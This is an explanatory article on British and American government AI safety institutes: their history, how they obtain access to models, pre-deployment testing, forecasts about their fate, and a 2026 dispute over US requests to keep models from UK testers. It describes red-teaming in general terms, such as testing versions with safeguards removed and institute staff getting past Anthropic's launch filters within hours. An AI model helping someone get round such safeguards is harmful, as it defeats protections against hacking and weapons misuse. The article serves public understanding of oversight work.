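# Government AI safety institutes: what was predicted of them and what they can do

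## What the government testing institutes are

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most advanced AI models and study their risks. The British government opened the first in November 2023, and the American government announced its own the same week. About ten other countries have since set up similar bodies. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one has been renamed twice, though much of its published work dates from when it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes test some models before public release, but only with the developers' agreement, because neither can compel a company to hand over a model.

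Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The models in this category change as AI improves. In November 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) called OpenAI's GPT-4 the most powerful language model open to the public, but it is no longer at the frontier. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set up the British institute, ministers admitted that the term was contested. They also made the institute's remit a little wider than the term suggests, including open-source systems, and narrow systems built for a single task if those could do enough harm.

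### Why governments wanted their own testers

ChatGPT's abilities surprised governments when it came out in late 2022. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the founding paper of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

Part of the case for the institutes was that they could independently check AI companies' test results. In 2023, most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, without a common standard, and no government or outside group could verify the results. The companies also had a financial interest in the outcome. In its launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to make sure that developers were not "marking their own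 homework".

Another argument concerned national security. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government concluded that only governments could run such tests. It also argued that officials who did not understand the technology would write poor rules for it, so the institute's findings would inform any later regulation.

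The security argument is the strongest reason for having a tester inside the state. A university or a private auditor with good access could deal with the problem of companies marking their own homework, and ministers can hire advisers. "Only governments" probably overstates the security argument, since contractors with security clearances often do secret work for governments, but somebody in government still has to hold the secrets and decide what to ask. The argument is still used in Washington, where CAISI presented its 2026 agreements with developers as agreements on "national security testing".

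### What pre-deployment testing means

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it next month. Under an agreement with an institute, the company gives the institute's staff access now so they can test whether the model could help a person with little training break into another company's computer network.

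The model would probably refuse a direct request, because developers add safeguards, the training and filters that make a released model turn down dangerous requests. So the company gives the testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently do this for CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testers have this version attack practice networks with known weaknesses, count how many it breaks into, and compare the score with those of earlier models. They may then try to argue or trick the public version past its refusals. They send their findings to the company, which can strengthen the filters, postpone the release, or go ahead as planned. On release day, the company usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and risks, and it may mention the government's tests.

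Testing a model without its safeguards measures what an attacker could use after getting past them, though it can look unfair to the developer because no customer will ever use that version. In 2023 the British government's view was that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person from misusing a model, and a thief who stole the model could remove them. Testing the finished product measures how much work an attacker would need to do to defeat the safeguards.

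By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. That figure probably includes tests done after release, because NIST gives it just after describing tests both before and after release. Experts from other parts of the American government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The British and American institutes have run some pre-deployment tests jointly.

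Institutes do a lot of testing after models are released. Some developers, including several of the leading Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An institute can test these without permission, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

A good result from any of these tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The founding paper warned that evaluations might miss the upper limit of a model's abilities and might not establish that safeguards work. If testers find no dangerous ability, the model may still have one that their methods did not draw out.

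### How the two institutes began

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. In June Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety work. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with delegates from 27 governments and the heads of the leading AI companies. On the second day he announced that the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release, and that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The research team moved to the institute, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The technology department kept the Taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and building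 up Britain's own AI capabilities.

Perrigo reported at the time that Sunak did not explain how the access deal differed from the promise the companies had made in June, or say what kind of access governments would get. It could have meant the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run and alter it freely, or only an API, a connection for sending a model questions and receiving its answers. The officials at Bletchley did not try to agree on enforceable rules. Some of those present disliked the companies' prominence. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained of "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

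Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in a speech in London on 1 November 2023. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models, and to share the results of safety tests before release. The order did not give the institute a right to access the models themselves, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

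Harris described a body that would mostly produce guidance, including guidelines for evaluating the risks of AI systems and advice to regulators on matters such as watermarks for AI-generated material and algorithmic discrimination. The administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency suited to that role. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that partners with NIST, describes the agency's work as "measurement science, standards, and technology". By August 2024 the emphasis had shifted to testing, which NIST (2024) listed before guidelines in describing the institute's task. The Americans had therefore added testers to an agency that writes standards, whereas the British institute grew out of a research team that was already testing models.

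### Where they sit in government

Both bodies have changed their names without changing their parent departments.

| Date | Name | Parent body |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
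| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | NIST, US Commerce Department |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, US Commerce Department |
| In use by October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, US Commerce Department |

The newest American name follows the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The British and American institutes belong to an international network with institutes from other countries, including Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and now appears on NIST's list of announcements as the International Network for Advanced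 AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation and directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its leaders answer to the secretary of state, who answers to Parliament. Ministers created it through a policy paper rather than an act of Parliament, so it was quick to set up, and a later minister could reshape it just as quickly.

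The US centre formally reports through NIST to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but during 2026 the White House began to bypass that arrangement. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

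By 8 November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a "tiny" division with no permanent leader, although NIST had quoted a director, Chris Fall, as recently as May. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and the exact arrangement is unclear, but the accounts agree that control was moving from the Commerce Department towards the White House.

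None of these superiors has given either institute the power to demand access to a model. British ministers wrote in 2023 that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems and that they would ask the companies to provide it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists setting up "voluntary agreements" with developers among the American centre's tasks. Under these agreements, companies give access that no law requires. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the executive order on AI and cybersecurity Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models either. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, and neither institute can penalise it for doing so.

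### Testers, standards bodies and regulators

The institutes test AI but do not regulate it, though people often speak as if they did. Car safety shows how testers, standards bodies and regulators differ. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, but a car with a poor rating can stay on sale. The International Organization for Standardization, a standards body, brings engineers together to agree on methods, such as how to build a crash-test dummy, so that different laboratories get comparable results. A manufacturer can ignore such a standard unless a law or a customer requires it. A regulator, in this case a national approval authority, decides whether the manufacturer may sell the car.

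UK AISI tests AI systems and has a research arm. The UK government said in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations are not a pass/fail test, that it will not certify any system as safe, and that it has no responsibility for release decisions. Its staff can tell a company and a minister what they found, but the company decides what to do about it.

CAISI is part of NIST, a standards body. Its staff evaluate models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks, biological threats or chemical weapons, and work with NIST colleagues to help industry write voluntary standards. If anything, CAISI is less like a regulator than its British counterpart. NIST says the centre's duties also include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and serving as industry's main point of contact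 in the federal government. These duties give its officials good reason to stay on friendly terms with developers, as does their need for developers' models.

These boundaries are firmer in law than in practice. A test with no legal force can still delay a release if the developer believes the finding or worries about how ministers and customers will respond. One source of pressure is government purchasing, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, to support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. The seller loses money if an agency declines to buy its model, even though the model isn't banned. A gatekeeper is a body whose findings can delay, restrict or stop a release, whether by law or through this kind of pressure.

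Supporters and sceptics of the institutes were often making predictions about different jobs. Some doubted that government staff would get access to models or understand them, which is a doubt about whether the institutes can work as testers. Others expected the institutes to become gatekeepers, which depends on companies or ministers acting on the test results. An institute's capacity includes obtaining a model, testing it competently, reporting the results and affecting what happens next, and it can fail at any of these steps. For example, a developer could read the results of excellent tests and ignore them, or officials could block a release because of a bad test.

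## What supporters and sceptics predicted

Most of the best-known early statements about the institutes were promises or warnings rather than forecasts. A prime minister who announces that companies will share their models with the government is making a promise, which the companies can break. If a lawyer expects a new president to close an institute, that is a forecast, and it is wrong if the institute stays open. Warnings are harder to judge. If someone warns that officials could close an institute unless Congress protects it, and the institute survives, the warning was not wrong and may even have helped.

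### What governments and companies promised

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023, Sunak said the "early or priority access" promised by three leading AI companies would help to build better evaluations and to understand the systems' risks and opportunities. He did not say which models this covered, how long before release the government would get them, or what its researchers could do with them. The trade site Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, and its answer, quoted in Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, was one sentence of support with no details. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

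In September, the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, described a bigger promise than Sunak had in June. He wrote in the Taskforce's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that the companies had committed to "deep model access" so that his researchers could evaluate models without constraints. Sunak had not said how deep the access would be.

British officials then described the agreement reached at Bletchley Park on 2 November in three ways. The most cautious description is in the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that tests "should" take place before and after deployment. The governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances"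 and to share results where they could do so safely. No company committed to handing over any particular model.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the same deal a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. In another summit paper, the UK government described it as an agreement to "state-led testing". People who heard the speech could reasonably have expected governments to test every important model before its public release, which is more than the cooperation that the chair's statement alone would have led them to expect. One commitment had a rough deadline, as the new institute was to have its evaluations ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

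In the institute's founding paper, the UK government said it would seek access for "unhindered" evaluations. It was also developing ways for companies to respond to the institute's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks". This was the closest ministers came to promising that tests would affect releases. They also promised to fund the institute at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, if it could show that it still needed the money.

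The company executives quoted in the UK government's launch press release expected less. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to independent evaluations and safety research, Sam Altman of OpenAI to progress in the science of measuring risks, and Nick Clegg of Meta to "workable benchmarks". None of them predicted that the institute would have a say over what their companies released.

### Who expected gatekeepers

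Perrigo reported that some delegates at Bletchley hoped for more than testing and saw the summit as a step towards an international framework that could enforce a pause in training large models. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, opposed a pause at the time but thought the industry would have to consider one seriously within about five years. Neither view is a prediction that the new institutes would control releases.

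National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, an attack on US AISI published in October 2024, gave the plainest expectation of that sort. It described the institute as a regulator that Congress had never authorised and that could shape AI's future. It also accused the largest AI companies of asking Congress to let the institute regulate them, which probably overstates what they wanted. In the passage of their letter quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, the companies asked Congress to write the existing work at NIST into law and argued that this would protect American influence.

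The supporters who cared most about control over releases usually asked for new legal powers, because they thought the institutes would be too weak to act as gatekeepers without them.

### The argument that voluntary tests would change little

*Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, a Guardian article by Max von Thun and Georg Riekeles from November 2023, dismissed the Bletchley testing deal as "entirely voluntary". Its main concern was market power, and von Thun was Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The article argued that such deals give the biggest companies a privileged seat when governments discuss regulation. It also argued that the deals suit the industry's claim that the public is safest when a few companies have exclusive control of AI models. It called for governments to enforce competition law and impose binding duties on dominant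 firms.

This criticism of the plan as it stood implied a forecast that companies would go on doing as they liked. But a reader could accept everything the two wrote about market power and still expect the tests to find something useful.

Six months later there was some experience to judge by. For *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of AI and data on society, spoke to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations. The paper concluded that the tests had some value for exploring what models could do but could not show that AI products were safe. A developer can train a model on the questions it will face, or choose tests on which it does well. Small changes after a test can override a model's safety features, so the version a safety institute tested may behave differently from the one the public gets. *Safety first?* calls this a "bait-and-switch"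 risk.

They also argued that safety depends on how people use a system. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a new medicine and for what, but companies build very different products on the same AI model, so testing the model alone reveals little about any of them. Testers usually had to work through an API and could not inspect the training data, which made it harder to anticipate dangerous abilities. The authors cited press reports that most major developers were already failing to give early access.

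Their central objection was that the British institute had no legal power to block a release or attach conditions to it. They considered testing "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". They asked Parliament to give the institute and other regulators powers to demand models and training data and to keep dangerous products off the market. They expected a proper system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps funded partly by an industry levy.

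The point about context is sound, but British ministers had said from the start that the institute would not declare any system safe. For some dangers, the model also matters more than the product around it, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can build whatever application the attack needs. The claim that tests are meaningless without legal powers is much bolder, and a single developer who fixed a serious flaw because of a government test would refute it. One such case would not settle the deeper worry about what a company does when acting on a finding would be very expensive.

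### Doubts about hiring

Some people doubted that governments could understand the technology. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said of frontier AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted him in the UK government's September progress report and replied that this "cannot be true" if society is to cope with the pace of change, which is a reason for governments to recruit experts but not evidence that they could.

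Hogarth cited his recruiting as evidence. When he arrived in June, he wrote, the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years' combined experience, and he planned to make it about ten times larger again. Some of the early recruits stayed with their old employers, so the government could use their expertise even where it could not afford to hire them outright. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and two founders of a non-profit came on secondment.

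Pay was still a problem. Hogarth conceded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce second progress report*, published in October, that the Taskforce could not compete on pay and would have to rely on its mission. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of building the team. After the summit, public AI bodies, including the British institute, advertised many jobs at a fraction of industry salaries. According to Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, the adverts seemed to be aimed at recent graduates, and some people feared this would put off the best candidates.

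City AM's *Britain badly needs a godfather of AI regulation* said Whitehall's restrictive pay bands made it hard to recruit experts, but that ministers could get round them, since more than 400 managers in the National Health Service earned over £150,000. The obstacle was real, but nobody specified how many experts would be too few, or by what date.

### Forecasts that Trump would close the American institute

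Forecasts became much clearer after Donald Trump won the election in November 2024. He had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and many people assumed that this would also end the institute. *Think Donald Trump’s AI policy plans are predictable?* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Adam Aft, a technology lawyer at Baker McKenzie, put the institute among the parts of the order that Trump was most likely to eliminate and expected this to be one of the first and easiest changes.

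A day earlier, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had been more guarded in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). It warned that revoking the order could disrupt or even end the institute's testing before release, depending on what Trump replaced the order with.

One step in Aft's reasoning was weak, because the institute depended less on the order than it seemed to. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* explained that department officials had set up the institute by an administrative decision. Revoking the order would therefore not close it automatically, though those officials could change its scope or abolish it without asking Congress.

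In *Robert Cousineau's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cousineau described betting that the institute would close after Trump revoked the order. Cousineau later sold at a small profit because the institute's link to the order was weaker than expected, and guessed without much confidence that Trump would reorganise the institute instead.

Other observers had expected the institute to survive, or thought it had a good chance. Air Street Press' *State of AI outtakes 3* found little evidence that the industry wanted to dismantle it. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), the Republican senator Mike Rounds praised NIST's technical services to the rest of government, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich said there was relative consensus in the Senate that NIST's role mattered. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason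 University's Mercatus Center, had argued that a Republican administration would leave room, as a Democratic one did not, for focused work on major AI risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Goldman that Trump might even let Elon Musk choose the institute's leaders.

Closure looked most likely in February 2025. Staff at NIST were expecting 497 job cuts that would leave the institute "gutted", according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure, and neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, according to Fortune (2025). The institute was unusually vulnerable because almost all its staff were still on probation, and the administration's first staffing instructions seemed to tell agencies to fire probationary employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's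 *On the US AI Safety Institute* reports that the administration later clarified that this was not an order, and the threat passed. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reports that Republican senators including Rounds, Todd Young and Jerry Moran had also resisted gutting the agency.

### The few probabilities

Hardly any of these people put a number on what they expected. When Aft called the institute one of the parts most likely to go, he could have meant a 60% chance or a 95% chance. Most of the available figures come from small groups on the websites Manifold, where people bet with play money, and Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts. In Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024), traders gave a 34% chance that Congress would raise the institute's funding for 2026 if Trump won, and the figure later slipped to 30%.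 In Manifold's *Will Paul Christiano remain US Head of AI Safety for a year?*, traders gave an 80% chance that Christiano, whom the institute had appointed in April 2024, would last a year in the job if Trump won. Closure of the institute would have counted as a "no", so they must have put the risk of closure by April 2025 at about 20% or less.

The forecast most directly about closure is also the hardest to interpret, because it partly reflects doubt about the question's wording. Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, which asked about an announcement during 2025, stood at 48%, but by then the administration had already renamed the body CAISI and traders were arguing about whether that counted. The person running another Manifold market, on whether the institute would cease to exist, had the same difficulty, because Christiano still seemed to be in place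 but the mission appeared to have changed.

In about October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that the American government would have a formal veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028. They gave a 25% chance that it would make safety checks mandatory by 20 January 2029. Forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative correctly ended at a 1% chance that the federal government would enact legislation substantively regulating AI before 2026, though final forecasts are usually easy when a question is about to close.

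### Six claims to test

The promises, forecasts and warnings can be turned into six claims about what the institutes would do.

| Claim | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| The institutes will get models early | Leading developers regularly provide new frontier models before release, with enough time and access for serious tests | Developers often release first, or offer too little time or only the access a customer gets |
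| They will hire experts | People with frontier research experience join, stay and run the tests | Senior posts stay empty, or experts leave faster than the institutes can replace them |
| Their tests will find things developers missed | A developer or a published report confirms a flaw or ability that the developer's own tests had not found | Government testers only repeat what developers already know, or miss dangers that others soon discover |
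| They will survive a change of government | The new government keeps a working team that tests frontier models, under any name | The new government closes the body, or keeps the name and ends the testing |
| The public will learn the results | The institutes publish findings on named models, soon enough and in enough detail for outsiders to use | Only companies and officials see the findings, or the public gets a passing mention in a system card |
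| Their findings will affect releases | Developers delay, restrict or change releases because of what the institutes found | Developers release models unchanged whatever the testers report |

Sunak never defined "early". A company could give an institute a model the day before launch and say it had kept its word, so the claim about early access should count as right only if institutes get enough time to test the models. It would be only partly right if just two of the ten companies at the Bletchley session cooperated fully.

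Hogarth measured expertise by the years of experience of the people who joined, not by whether they did good work or stayed. The claim about missed dangers follows from the complaint that companies were marking their own homework, because an outside tester who always reaches the same result as the company adds little except reassurance. This claim is also the hardest of the six to score, because institutes and developers keep many findings private. Silence could mean that the testers found nothing or that nobody announced what they found.

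The Manifold disputes show why survival needs to be defined before anyone counts the results. Here, an institute survives if its work continues, even under a new name or remit, although people who cared most about the abandoned subjects may fairly feel that their institute is gone. The claim also applies to Britain, where Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024.

The UK government promised only to share findings "appropriately", and some secrecy is reasonable. An institute can withhold the details of a biological weapons test without breaking that promise, but the public is no better informed if it never reveals whether the model gave dangerous help.

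The last claim has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, the institute influences a release, for example when a developer repairs a filter after a government test and still launches on schedule. In the strong form, the institute acts as a gatekeeper, and the company holds back a model it wanted to launch.

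## How the institutes obtain models to test

The conditions under which a developer shares an unreleased model limit what any test can find. Governments announce their agreements with developers in general terms, and most of the practical details come out later in the developers' system cards.

### What an access agreement contains

In the United States, the institute and the developer sign a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do but is not normally enforceable in court. NIST announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It described them as a framework for receiving major new models before and after their public release, but did not say how long before release it would receive them.

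CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. According to NIST, the new versions reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and are meant partly to keep the government informed about international competition in AI. They also support "voluntary product improvements", so companies can decide for themselves whether to fix the problems CAISI finds.

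One of the fullest public accounts of a model handover concerns Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous requests about biology and hacking. Anthropic lifted the relevant filters from Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of vetted partners.

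According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, UK AISI tested both models. The institute received early checkpoints of Mythos 5 (copies saved before the model was finished) to test its hacking ability and autonomy. It also received the launch version of Fable 5's filters against hacking requests, so that its staff could try to get past them.

An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model may change before release, which is a form of the "bait-and-switch" risk that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in 2024. The final version is the right one to test, but it is ready only shortly before launch. Developers have the same problem when they test their own models. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests for this release on an earlier copy without safeguards. It expected the finished model to have broadly similar abilities, but did not compare the two directly.

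The form of access also matters. Anthropic ran a competition that paid people for getting past its filters. Contestants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a filter blocked them. In the public part, they attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind filters similar to Fable 5's. By contrast, UK AISI's staff attacked the actual launch filters with automated and manual methods, and Anthropic let them choose the tests.

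Access to a model's weights would go further still, but developers have a good reason to refuse it, because each extra copy could be stolen. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, warning that even now the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing the models.

The classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow probably matters most for weapons, because officials can keep their questions secret from the company.

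The main weakness of the June handover was the short testing time. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers found a way to get single questions past Fable 5's filters. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. In the card, the institute called these "interim results from a compressed testing window" and warned readers not to treat the hours spent as a measure of how strong the filters were.

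Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. A team that had worked for two or three days could not fully check that claim. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent five days just adapting an existing attack of its own to the launch version of the filters.

Developers have few obligations to the institutes beyond providing access. Anthropic wrote that outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions, but it did not promise to wait for those findings. It printed UK AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words and said it would keep working with the institute to test the filters.

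### The argument over early access in 2024

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not given UK AISI early access to their new models. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to put into practice.

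Other accounts contradicted the story. Part of the disagreement was about what the companies had promised. The companies had broken their word if Sunak's summit speech described the deal correctly, but not if the chair's more cautious statement did.

It is harder to tell whether developers had shared models in practice. In May 2024, UK AISI published results for five models that were already public, identifying them by colour instead of name. This fits Politico's story, but the institute might have published the same results even if developers had also shared unreleased models in confidence.

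In June, Anthropic announced that UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and had shared the results with US AISI. Politico was probably right about most of the models released up to that April, but within about two months of its story, at least one company had voluntarily shared a model before release.

### Written agreements and joint tests

The American agreements of August 2024 covered access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with UK AISI, which had been testing models for longer.

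That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. They published their reports about four weeks after Sonnet's launch and two weeks after o1's. In both, they warned that their time and resources had been limited.

Within four months of signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had each handed over an important model early. But early access does not always mean that an institute attacks a product before its release. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a statement by OpenAI, CAISI's staff used this access to learn how the system was built, and attacked the product only after its release. The early access probably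 made those attacks better.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been the most forthcoming company in Politico's story, but a year later it faced complaints. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish a document on the model's safety until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise.

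They meant the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies had agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Time reported that the institute had received the model only after its public release. If so, Google's reply was accurate but did not answer the main complaint, because a test after release cannot influence the decision to release.

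The words "if at all" make it hard to show that Google broke the Seoul pledge by leaving the institute out. The parliamentarians' complaint about openness was stronger, since outsiders could not tell at launch who had tested the model. No one produced evidence that the delay made Gemini 2.5 Pro dangerous. The episode shows that a large developer could release a leading model before UK AISI had seen it and face no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

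### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers, including most of the American companies with the strongest models. The five did not include Meta or Mistral, which had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley.

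The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of AI models, possibly requiring government clearance before release. The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports appeared, but they probably still signed under some political pressure. A developer that expects compulsory checks has a reason to sign a voluntary agreement first, either to make the checks seem unnecessary or to influence how they work.

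CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by that day, which suggests that it was getting models regularly, although the total does not show how many models its staff saw before release. Two years earlier, its predecessor had not yet signed an agreement with any developer.

### How Washington kept new models from British testers

The most serious interruption to British access came in autumn 2026, and the American government was at least partly responsible.

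Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Eight days later, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had bypassed UK AISI for the first time. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did have access. Both articles drew on a Financial Times report.

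Anthropic had said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Britain's Cabinet Office did not address the missing model in its reply, saying only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

Other developers were still cooperating. In the week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, which came out on 3 September. At that stage the problem appeared to affect only one company, although Kelly reported fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

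On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's cyber office, the ONCD, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Neither company would comment.

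The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, a reason also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

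The security argument makes some sense for a model like Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws in important software, a government will want to fix its own systems before more people get access to the model. The argument is much weaker for a model about to go on general sale, because a small team of allied testers adds little risk when thousands of strangers will be using it within days.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's story. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to these launches and described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. The companies had not confirmed this.

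The White House was asking for access to models before other testers. UK AISI could still have tested a model before launch if American officials had finished a month ahead. But developers often leave only a few days for outside tests, so testers who have to wait for the Americans may not get access until the model is public.

The evidence that the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1 is not conclusive. Butcher presents the request as the cause, and Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to have complied. The official's claim that this was a standing policy and Anthropic's remark about working with the government are consistent with that explanation. But the request became public three weeks after the launch, and OpenAI had shared Astra with the British in the meantime. Sharing Astra would fit the policy only if the Americans had already finished with it.

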